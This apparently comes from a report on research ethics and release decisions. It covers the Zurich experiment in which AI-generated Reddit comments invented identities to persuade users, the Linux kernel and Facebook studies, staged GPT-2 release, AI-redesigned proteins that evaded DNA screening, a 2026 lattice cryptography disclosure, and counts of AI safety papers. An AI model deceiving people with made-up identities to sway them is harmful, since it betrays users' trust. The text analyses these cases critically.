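The moderators replied that their members had come to talk to people and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They also noted that OpenAI had tested persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without contacting anyone. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*) that they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and listed earlier studies the forum had taken part in. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell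 University's Citizens and Technology Lab, thought the damage went beyond those who received the comments, because members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said that before allowing a study without consent, a committee should check that the risk is no greater than in daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge is worth the intrusion. She said researchers should also inform people as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, just as researchers need a school's permission to study its pupils. She thought the false trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but acknowledged that she might not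 have predicted it.

A committee could reduce that uncertainty by asking to see the system's output first. The Zurich team could have run its models on old posts without publishing the replies, and the committee could have read a few dozen of them. Invented identities would almost certainly have appeared. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the released archive and found that the AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of comments. It referred to characteristics of the people it was addressing in 46%, and 67% of comments did at least one of these. Someone on the team had supposedly read every comment before posting it, so with false identities this common, the checker was evidently looking for other kinds of harm.

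The decision not to publish did little to keep the findings private. Retraction Watch posted a copy of the draft after the researchers withdrew access to theirs, and Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed have since published a labelled version of the data. They describe their project as exempt from board review because it analysed public posts by machines and contained no personal information. This is how the rules usually work, so no board had to consider whether a catalogue of persuasive techniques would be more useful to people who detect bots or to people who build them.

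### The Linux kernel study at the University of Minnesota

At the University of Minnesota, a board with stronger powers decided that a controversial study fell outside its remit. The researchers wanted to know whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can propose changes to the kernel, and experienced programmers called maintainers, some of them volunteers, decide which to accept. In 2020, without telling the maintainers about the test, the researchers submitted a few small changes that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced flaws.

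The researchers said they had not thought of the work as research on human subjects, so they did not apply to the board before starting. They asked the board afterwards, and it determined that the study was not human research. They also said they had stopped the maintainers from merging the flawed code.

The word "about" helps explain the board's decision. The researchers interacted with maintainers and recorded their responses, which sounds like research on people, but they said they were studying the code review process. A board member who knew little about open-source software might well have accepted this. The maintainers disagreed, because the researchers had deceived them and used up their working time to find out whether they would make a mistake.

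In April 2021, after receiving more faulty changes from the same research group, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university and began removing its earlier ones. The group said the new changes had nothing to do with the experiment, but the maintainers no longer had much reason to believe it. Programmers then rechecked more than 400 past contributions and found most of them sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, had already accepted.

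The maintainers could shut the university out of a project that its computer scientists wanted to work on, a sanction that neither the board nor the conference had used. It was effective, but it came after the experiment and also punished colleagues who had not taken part.

### The Facebook emotion study

If a company runs an experiment, a university's ethics board may see only the results. For one week in 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to show fewer emotionally positive or negative posts, then measured the emotional content of what those users wrote. Two Cornell University researchers worked on the study with a Facebook employee. Cornell's board concluded that it didn't need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had access only to the results.

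The paper caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014. The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, added a note that raised concerns about consent but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. Facebook defended the purpose of the research but later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way, according to Swissinfo.

The imagined team with the persuasive language model could take the same route. If the colleague at the company tested the messages on customers and gave the university only anonymous totals, the student and her supervisor could publish a study of a thousand people whom no university board had protected. This need not involve any dishonesty, since companies routinely test different versions of their products on users. A board has no authority over a test that would have gone ahead without the university.

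### What famous cases reveal about ordinary practice

These cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often. They became known because the researchers came forward or published and the people affected objected. Journalists have nothing to report when a board quietly persuades a team to ask for consent, and a study that a board refuses usually produces no paper. Failures that nobody discovers are also missing from the public record, so these cases don't show whether that record makes boards look more or less effective than they are.

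These cases are also unusual for AI research because they involved deceiving people on a well-known platform. Most AI projects involve neither deception nor contact with strangers. Because the board never reviews those projects, its remit probably matters more for them than the quality of its decisions.

Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review of research using Reddit data, which found that only 13.9% of the studies mentioned an institutional review board or a similar term. The share that went through review may be higher, because some researchers may have obtained approval or an exemption without mentioning it. Many others would have needed neither because they only read public posts.

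Boards' own files would be better evidence. An investigator could randomly sample AI projects at several universities, including projects that never went to a board, and record how many the board reviewed, changed or refused. Comparing the original applications with the completed studies would show how often researchers depart from what the board approved, as the Zurich team allegedly did.

### Proposals to widen the boards' remit

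The most direct reform would be to drop the instruction on long-range effects. If the rules also covered projects without human subjects, a board could then ask what a molecule-designing model might be used for.

Academic freedom is a serious objection, as the regulation's own example of effects on public policy helps to show. A board that could weigh such effects might refuse a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the likely conclusion. Limiting the new power to severe physical harm, such as help with chemical weapons, would reduce this danger but not remove it, because members would still be judging knowledge that does not yet exist. A board that counted distant harms would in fairness also have to count distant benefits, such as new medicines, and its estimates of both would be speculative.

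A narrower change would require boards to consider everyone the research itself might harm, whether or not they meet the definition of a subject. Some boards already do this. The requirement would have covered the Linux maintainers and the other members of r/changemyview. Boards would have to forecast what will happen during the study, which is far easier than predicting how others will use the results. The change would not address the misuse of a released model.

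Boards would also need people who understand the technology. Hantke and colleagues cite Macnish and van der Ham on the lack of technical expertise in university boards, and a proposal by Dirksen and others for "federated review boards" that would review security research at an early stage. US boards can already invite outside experts, who may advise but not vote. A shared specialist board could build up more experience because it would see more similar cases than any single university. But it would need money and a source of authority. A determined team could ignore the board if it could only advise, as in Zurich, while compulsory approval would mean that one mistaken refusal could block a project at every participating university.

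Delay is a problem for any of these schemes. The NAACL chairs found that preparing a protocol with an ethics board can take months, and an AI model may be out of date by the time a full committee meets. Reviewing every project that trains a model would also overload boards with harmless projects. Boards could use a short screening form to send only the worrying cases to a committee, but this would rely on researchers to recognise the risks in their own projects. The Minnesota team, for example, did not recognise that its study might involve human subjects.

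Some universities could leave the existing boards as they are and review risks to society separately, as Stanford does before it releases certain grants. This avoids giving a committee set up to protect participants a task its members weren't chosen for. But a review tied to funding covers only teams that need the money.

The r/changemyview moderators proposed that researchers get permission from the community first. This would be the quickest proposal to adopt, and Zurich's committee has promised to move in that direction. It gives a say to people who know what their members would tolerate, but it could also give a veto to those with something to hide, such as a platform owner when researchers want to test whether it enforces its own rules against fraud. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking a forum's members in general terms whether they would accept deceptive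 research, without saying when or how it would happen, but suspected that most members of r/changemyview would have said no. The US exemption for deception works similarly, since participants can agree in advance to be misled.

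## Case reports: decisions to delay or withhold AI research

Universities and conferences can rarely prevent access to a finished result, so the decision to hold it back tends to fall to the researchers or their employer. In a few cases, they held work back openly enough for outsiders to follow what happened. Companies made most of these decisions, though academics advised on, imitated or deliberately defied them.

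### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions with different numbers of weights, also called parameters, and released only the smallest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released the rest in steps over nine months.

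| Date in 2019 | Size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing the research |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

During the delay, four research institutions studied the GPT-2 models under agreements with OpenAI. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to rate the credibility of news stories the models generated. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as one reason for releasing the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, and it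 produced consistent propaganda for four ideologies.

OpenAI's best detector of machine-written text was about 95% accurate, but the company thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. The gap matters because people wrote most of the text online. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and that the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of its flags would be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, 91% of its flags would be correct.

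Cornell and Middlebury had private access, so they could have run the same tests even if OpenAI had released nothing to the public. Only observing how strangers used the smaller models required a public release.

Academic language researchers mostly disliked OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published within a day or so of the announcement, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract press coverage.

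Others tried to show that the delay was futile. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a replication of GPT-2, arguing that a malicious group could do the same. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, far less than OpenAI was taking. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also replicated the model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His restraint could do little once the Brown students had published, an example of the unilateralist's curse. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

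### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Grover, their fake news generator, in stages. They published the code immediately, shared the larger versions with researchers who requested them by email, and made those versions public several months later. They believed that attackers could easily build such a model themselves and that defenders needed to know what it could do.

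"Defending Against Neural Fake News" also made a technical argument for releasing Grover. The largest Grover model could recognise text from Grover models with 92% accuracy, which suggested that the best defence against a generator was the generator itself. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this. Its researchers detected GPT-2's text better with RoBERTa, a model designed for analysing text rather than writing it, than with a GPT-2 model of the same capacity. However, they had to train the detector on text that GPT-2 had written, and text from the larger versions worked best. Defenders therefore needed many samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI was able to publish without releasing the weights.

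Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he again argued for openness, saying this time that the models were dangerous and that researchers needed the tools to guard against misuse.

### What the delay did to misuse and to norms

OpenAI's staff watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical knowledge, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to press coverage of the announcement, so the warning may itself have been an attention hazard.

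OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring could not detect skilled groups working in private, and several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Even a perfect record of misuse would not show whether the delay worked, because low misuse in 2019 could also mean that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth a spammer's time. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

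The effect on norms is easier to trace because other organisations described what they were doing. Hugging Face and the Grover team explicitly adopted similar approaches, and AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator comparable in size to models already public. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, began a project with OpenAI on publication norms. It also co-hosted workshops in May 2020, after which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended that peer reviewers demand more of authors whose research is riskier.

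This influence had limits. Salesforce and the Brown students drew the opposite lesson from the same example, and nobody had authority to settle the matter. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to choose who gets early access during a staged release, so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing it. A year later Stability AI also staged its release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

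### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

Biologists had already fought over a more dangerous result. In 2011 two groups submitted papers on genetic changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one group, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led the other. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but had rarely spread between people.

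The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, but both journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to send the details to scientists and health agencies that needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

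Officials did not find a workable way to share the details selectively. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. The US board met again at the end of March, read revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions had made the danger look smaller, partly because Fouchier clarified that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The majority also gave more weight to the papers' value for monitoring wild strains. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

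The reversal shows that partial publication needs a trusted channel for sharing the omitted details. Without one, the board had to choose between giving them to everyone and keeping them from people who might use them to prepare for a pandemic. The first recommendation may still have been right, since the board was judging different texts with more information when it changed its position. The Dutch government had more power over publication, because it required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to the journal.

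### Evo 2: leaving data out before training

AI developers can also withhold an ability by never training it into the model. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released Evo 2, a DNA model it had built with Stanford University, the chip company Nvidia and others. The developers trained it to predict genetic sequences, using a very large collection of genomes. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria.

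The developers excluded certain viruses from the training data before training began, at a stage that neither conferences nor most ethics boards review. The exclusion also let them publish the weights, code and training data openly. When they tested the finished model, it performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as they had intended. As a result, scientists who study those viruses for good reasons, such as designing vaccines or protecting crops, get a worse tool.

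Outside researchers tested the exclusion and found that further training can restore part of the missing ability. In Shevlane's terms, the developers limited what the model could do on release but had no control over how others modified it. The exclusion still increases the skill and effort needed for misuse. It protects most against people who would use the model without modifying it, and least against a well-equipped laboratory.

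### AI-designed proteins and tiered access

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. In October 2025 a group led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised them. The group made none of the proteins, so it did not establish how many of the redesigns would have worked.

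The researchers had found the problem in 2023 and treated it like a software flaw, telling people who could fix it before they told the public. Developers of the screening programs then wrote upgrades, after which the programs caught an average of about 97% of the redesigns that the researchers judged most likely to work. A limited number of companies can install these upgrades for all their customers, but the upgrades don't help if a company doesn't screen its orders.

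The remaining 3% was one reason the group did not publish everything. The paper describes the findings, but the group gave the sensitive data and some of the code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva. Researchers who want this material have to apply, say who they are and what they plan to do, and accept conditions that are stricter for more hazardous material. Microsoft provided money to keep the service running, and *Science* accepted the arrangement.

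This arrangement is close to the second restricted level of Navaie's disclosure ladder, at which vetted outsiders can check the work, and it provides what officials lacked in 2012. But an outsider who doubts the 97% figure needs the non-profit's approval before testing it. The arrangement also depends on the non-profit judging applications well for many years, including those from countries where it has few contacts.

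### US policy on dual-use biology

The bird flu dispute led the US government to issue its first policy on overseeing dual-use biology in March 2012. A broader version, from May 2024, required institutions with federal funding to identify risky experiments on pathogens and toxins and to agree on precautions with the funder. The 2024 policy only encouraged oversight of computer models that could help design dangerous agents, so a project like Evo 2 would have depended on its developers' own caution.

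On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, at least until a new policy was ready. It gave the White House science office 120 days to write that policy and 90 days to revise the rules on screening DNA orders, but the office missed both deadlines.

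Under the order, an institution that broke the rules could also lose federal research money for up to five years. The 2011 board could not impose such penalties. The rules still do not cover privately funded work, although the order asked officials for a plan to cover it.

### The lattice cryptography papers, November 2026

By 2026, AI models were producing results that their developers hesitated to publish. In July, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and HAWK's designers later withdrew it. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation, but according to CyberScoop, Anthropic said it had not resolved how people should respond if a model found a flaw in cryptography that protects critical infrastructure.

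Its next major result concerned lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods based on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. These methods are meant to withstand quantum computers, which are still under development but could break much of today's encryption. The US standards agency, NIST, has adopted two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

In mid-November, about 20 cryptographers were gathering for a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic* reports that an Anthropic employee who could not attend posted a 283-page paper in the group's chat and asked members to share it only with close collaborators. CNN dates the message to 15 November, but the reviewers say it was sent on the 16th. The cryptographers read through the night, and the paper became the workshop's main topic.

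On 25 November, before anything was public, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early alarm came from people misreading this post. Over the following weekend a rumour spread that a company had broken RSA, an older method that protects much of the internet, though the paper had nothing to do with RSA. Elon Musk told his followers on 29 November that he had heard the rumour "from a few people".

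That same Sunday an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group listed 21 leading researchers there and promised a statement but gave no date. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis then explained that the group was independent and that he had not meant to announce anything. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, published the paper's title as a hash, a string of characters meant to be impossible to reverse. Someone recovered the title by the next morning.

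Anthropic published four papers on the evening of 30 November, two weeks after sharing the results, and the reviewers released their assessment shortly afterwards.

### What the reviewers concluded

The main paper describes an attack on "structured" lattices, whose extra mathematical regularity makes encryption faster. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the number of steps the attack takes grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as the structured components get larger. For a component of size n, with the number of components fixed, the attack takes about n^(O(log n)) steps on a quantum computer. This grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

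An attack whose number of steps grows more slowly with n can still be slower at the sizes people use. In an invented example, an old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old attack needs 2^128 steps and the new one needs 2^1280, so the new one is useless. At n = 8,192, they need 2^4096 and 2^3380, so the new attack is faster, though nobody could carry out either. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become more secure by adding components, so their stronger versions don't approach the sizes at which slower growth in n would make an attack faster.

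The reviewers estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the real attack needs against the weakest versions of the two standards. Before making this estimate, they used AI models to help optimise the attack, so they assessed more than Anthropic's version. They concluded that the standards were not compromised and that organisations should continue moving to them. They also expected the attack to improve soon, and advised users to choose the highest security level they could support and to combine methods with different mathematical foundations. The other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

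The reviewers were well qualified but not fully independent. Anthropic had chosen who would see the paper. One reviewer, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Experts in a narrow field have often designed the systems they are asked to assess. But anyone could check the reviewers' conclusion once the papers were public, and people with other interests agreed with it. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, told Reuters that many more surprising breakthroughs would be needed before the result became a real threat, according to The Standard's *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed.

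### Did silence cause needless alarm?

Many people who had spent the weekend preparing for a disaster were angry. Kostas Chalkias, co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, described teams that lost two nights' sleep and paid for consultants. The Block reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public. The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* quotes Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, who saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long", given that the result had no immediate implications.

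Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, puts more of the blame on commentators, who could have waited for the disclosure. The two weeks also gave the reviewers time to publish their assessment on the same evening as the papers. Without it, readers would have faced hundreds of pages of mathematics and a frightening headline. Murray's objection relies partly on hindsight, since the first readers did not immediately know whether the attack was practical.

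The silence of the last few days is harder to defend. By then Anthropic could have said that the paper did not concern RSA and broke no system in use, which would have given an attacker almost no information. The reviewers felt unable to say so themselves. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, a member of the group, told CNN that Anthropic's release date kept shifting and that it "wasn't our news to share".

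Such a statement might not have been enough. According to The Tech Portal, Aaronson wrote on 27 November that the coming breakthrough would not endanger deployed systems, but the rumours still grew. Also, if a company denies every false rumour, its silence about another rumour suggests that the rumour is true. Anthropic had a commercial interest in staying silent as well, since its share price rose 15% amid the rumours, as Metz notes in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*. This doesn't show that the company stayed silent on purpose, but it is a reason to agree in advance on who will correct a rumour and when.

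### The discoveries that remain unpublished

AI companies also made a more serious disclosure in private. On 2 December the US National Cyber Director's office, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged government and industry to upgrade faster. British officials said that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published papers, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026). thezvi attributes them to both OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, a broad assurance from Anthropic in November that encryption was safe could have been misleading, though a narrow one about the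 lattice papers would have been true.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods and to isolate and monitor anything they could not fix immediately. A day later, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised to retire older methods earlier, without giving new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

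James Lyne, head of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, told CNN that this was how such disclosures should work. The companies informed people who could organise a response, and officials issued practical advice without describing the flaws. Without those details, however, outsiders cannot check the claim that the threat is limited, and a bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first.

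Flaws may not stay secret long enough for systems to be repaired. Britain's timetable, which predates these events, calls for organisations to upgrade their most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the US agencies themselves expect AI with these abilities to spread to criminals and hostile states. If another group rediscovers a flaw within a year or two, many defenders will still be exposed, which is the problem Commey's model describes. Upgrading also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored to decrypt later.

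A company can avoid the dilemma by not looking for flaws. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and member of the review group, argues instead that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, since only failed attacks give anyone grounds to trust it. For this reason, the review group wants companies to report which systems withstood attacks by their models and how much effort went into those attacks. If one company stopped, it would avoid causing a crisis itself, but any flaw would remain for someone else to find.

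### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who decided | What they held back | For how long | Who could check | Did a fix exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | Journals and authors, on a US board's advice | Details needed to repeat the work | About six months at most | The board and selected experts | Only partial defences, such as vaccines and monitoring |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | The larger models | Up to nine months | Four partner institutions and groups with replications | No dependable detector |
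| Evo 2 | Its developers | Training data on viruses of eukaryotes | No end date | Anyone, since the weights are public | No defence against further training |
| AI-designed proteins | Authors and *Science* | Sensitive data and code | No fixed end date | Approved applicants | Yes, but incomplete |
| Lattice papers | Anthropic | All the results | Two weeks | Selected cryptographers and the US government | No practical attack to fix; alternatives available |
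| Cryptography in use | AI companies and the US government | All technical details | Continuing in December 2026 | Nobody outside the disclosure, as far as is known | Yes, but slow to install |

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the researchers in these cases had published at once. The absence of a known attack based on GPT-2 or the bird flu papers does not show whether the delays helped, because they may have prevented an attack or there may never have been one to prevent.

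The dates limit how much time some delays could have gained. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and the Brown students published their version in August. OpenAI therefore delayed access to a similar model by at most six months, and by less for any group able to build its own. The limit for the lattice papers is two weeks. The unpublished discoveries have no known limit yet, because nobody outside knows whether another group has found them.

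In the protein case, developers used the delay to upgrade the screening software before the paper appeared, and the researchers measured the improvement. Publishing first would have left customers with unrepaired software while the weakness was public. In the GPT-2 case, nine months of work on detection produced a tool that its makers thought too inaccurate to use alone. The difference fits the theory that early warning is most useful when someone can fix the problem centrally, although two cases from different fields are too few to test it.

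As with the ethics board cases, quiet decisions leave no record, so these examples are weak evidence of how often researchers should withhold a result. To make future cases more informative, an organisation that withholds a result could write down how soon it expects another group to find it, what defenders should have finished by then, and what kind of misuse would show that the decision was wrong. An outside body could keep this document sealed and open it on a fixed date. If the organisation had predicted two years and rivals published the result within a month, its next estimate would deserve less trust.

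## Publication and staffing counts: how much AI research academia reaches

OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies decided what to withhold, and no university or conference could have overruled them. Universities write most AI papers, but companies build almost all of the leading models, so how common this is depends on whether one counts papers or models. A conference can therefore set rules for thousands of papers and still have no say over the systems most people use.

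### Papers, models, people and computing power

In 2024 academia produced 68.1% of AI publications, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These shares exclude papers whose authors' employers are unknown. Companies, however, build most notable AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a hand-picked list of models notable for their performance, historical importance or citations. Of the 95 models on it from 2025, companies built 87 on their own and five with academics. One came from academia alone and two from elsewhere. Universities therefore contributed to at most eight, even if they had a part in both models from elsewhere.

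Industry's lead is several years old. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took industry jobs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

The share of new PhDs going to industry has since peaked. Stanford HAI, citing an annual survey, reports that it fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024 in the United States and Canada. (A chart in the same chapter gives 62.75%, evidently because it includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other situations.) The number going into academia rose from 79 to 145 over those two years, while the number going to industry barely changed, from 280 to 288. These figures don't separate permanent academic posts from temporary ones or count professors who leave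 for industry in mid-career.

Universities' share of the world's computing power is harder to establish. Stanford HAI estimates that total AI capacity equals 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it breaks this down by who designed the chips rather than who owns them. It also found that the models trained with the most computation came from industry. Developers with smaller budgets can sometimes still produce competitive models. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieved results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

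Academic rules can also reach company research through joint papers, because the academic co-authors may need their ethics board's approval. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that collaboration at leading conferences had expanded notably since about 2010. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the share of arXiv papers written jointly by academics and company researchers stayed well below what it would be if co-authors were picked at random. For example, if 80% of authors were academics, 20% worked for companies and every paper had two authors, random picking would make 32% of papers joint. The number of joint papers still grew, mainly because the total number of papers grew, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

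### How the definition of "safety" changes the count

Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety range from about 2% to more than 12%. The lowest comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, covers those three conferences and seven others. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compare five American AI companies with six American universities. All four studies used a machine learning model to sort the papers.

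| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Anything commonly linked to safety, security and similar concerns | about 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three conferences, 2025 | Risks from frontier systems and misalignment | 6.1% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 6.4% |
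| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 12.5% |

Although ETO defines safety research very broadly, it reports the smallest share because it divides by all AI research. Strauss and colleagues divide only by papers on generative AI, where safety questions come up more often. The share also depends on the year. At the three conferences in the LessWrong post, it rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, counted before that year's NeurIPS. Silva found similar growth, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, but the two counts are only partly independent because 59% of the papers in Silva's come from the same three conferences.

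Changing the definition within one dataset has an even larger effect. Over all eight years, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2% of those accepted. Of these, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Someone who regards that as ordinary science would arrive at 3.0%. Someone interested only in the most direct work on catastrophe might count the papers on these topics:

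- tests for dangerous capabilities (55)
- scheming and deception by AI systems (34)
- control, meaning ways to limit the harm from a system that may be working against its operators (9)
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave (5)
- biological risk (3)

That is 106 papers, or 0.2%. A university could truthfully cite any of these figures to show that academia was studying AI safety a great deal or hardly at all.

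Silva objects that the usual definition of AI safety counts weapons and loss of control as catastrophes but puts racial discrimination under "ethics", which prejudges whose harm is an emergency. Silva found that eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and that none named Black communities. The method partly explains this result. Each paper went into exactly one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias was unlikely to count as safety. This problem has less effect on another of Silva's findings, that only three of 254 papers focused on race, across all categories, described the harm in the language of safety.

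The definition also affects governance. A conference that uses Silva's narrow definition to recruit safety reviewers may end up with people who know a lot about misaligned models but little about harms such as a hospital algorithm that refers fewer Black patients for treatment.

### Who writes safety research

Strauss and colleagues found more safety and reliability papers with authors from the six universities (795) than from the five companies (383). These papers made up a slightly larger share of the companies' generative AI research, about 15% compared with 12% for the universities. Both percentages assume that the study's table lists safety papers separately from the rest, as its totals imply.

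Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, the companies had about 78 citations per paper and the universities 22, with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence on safety, since people who use a company's popular model often cite the paper that introduced it.

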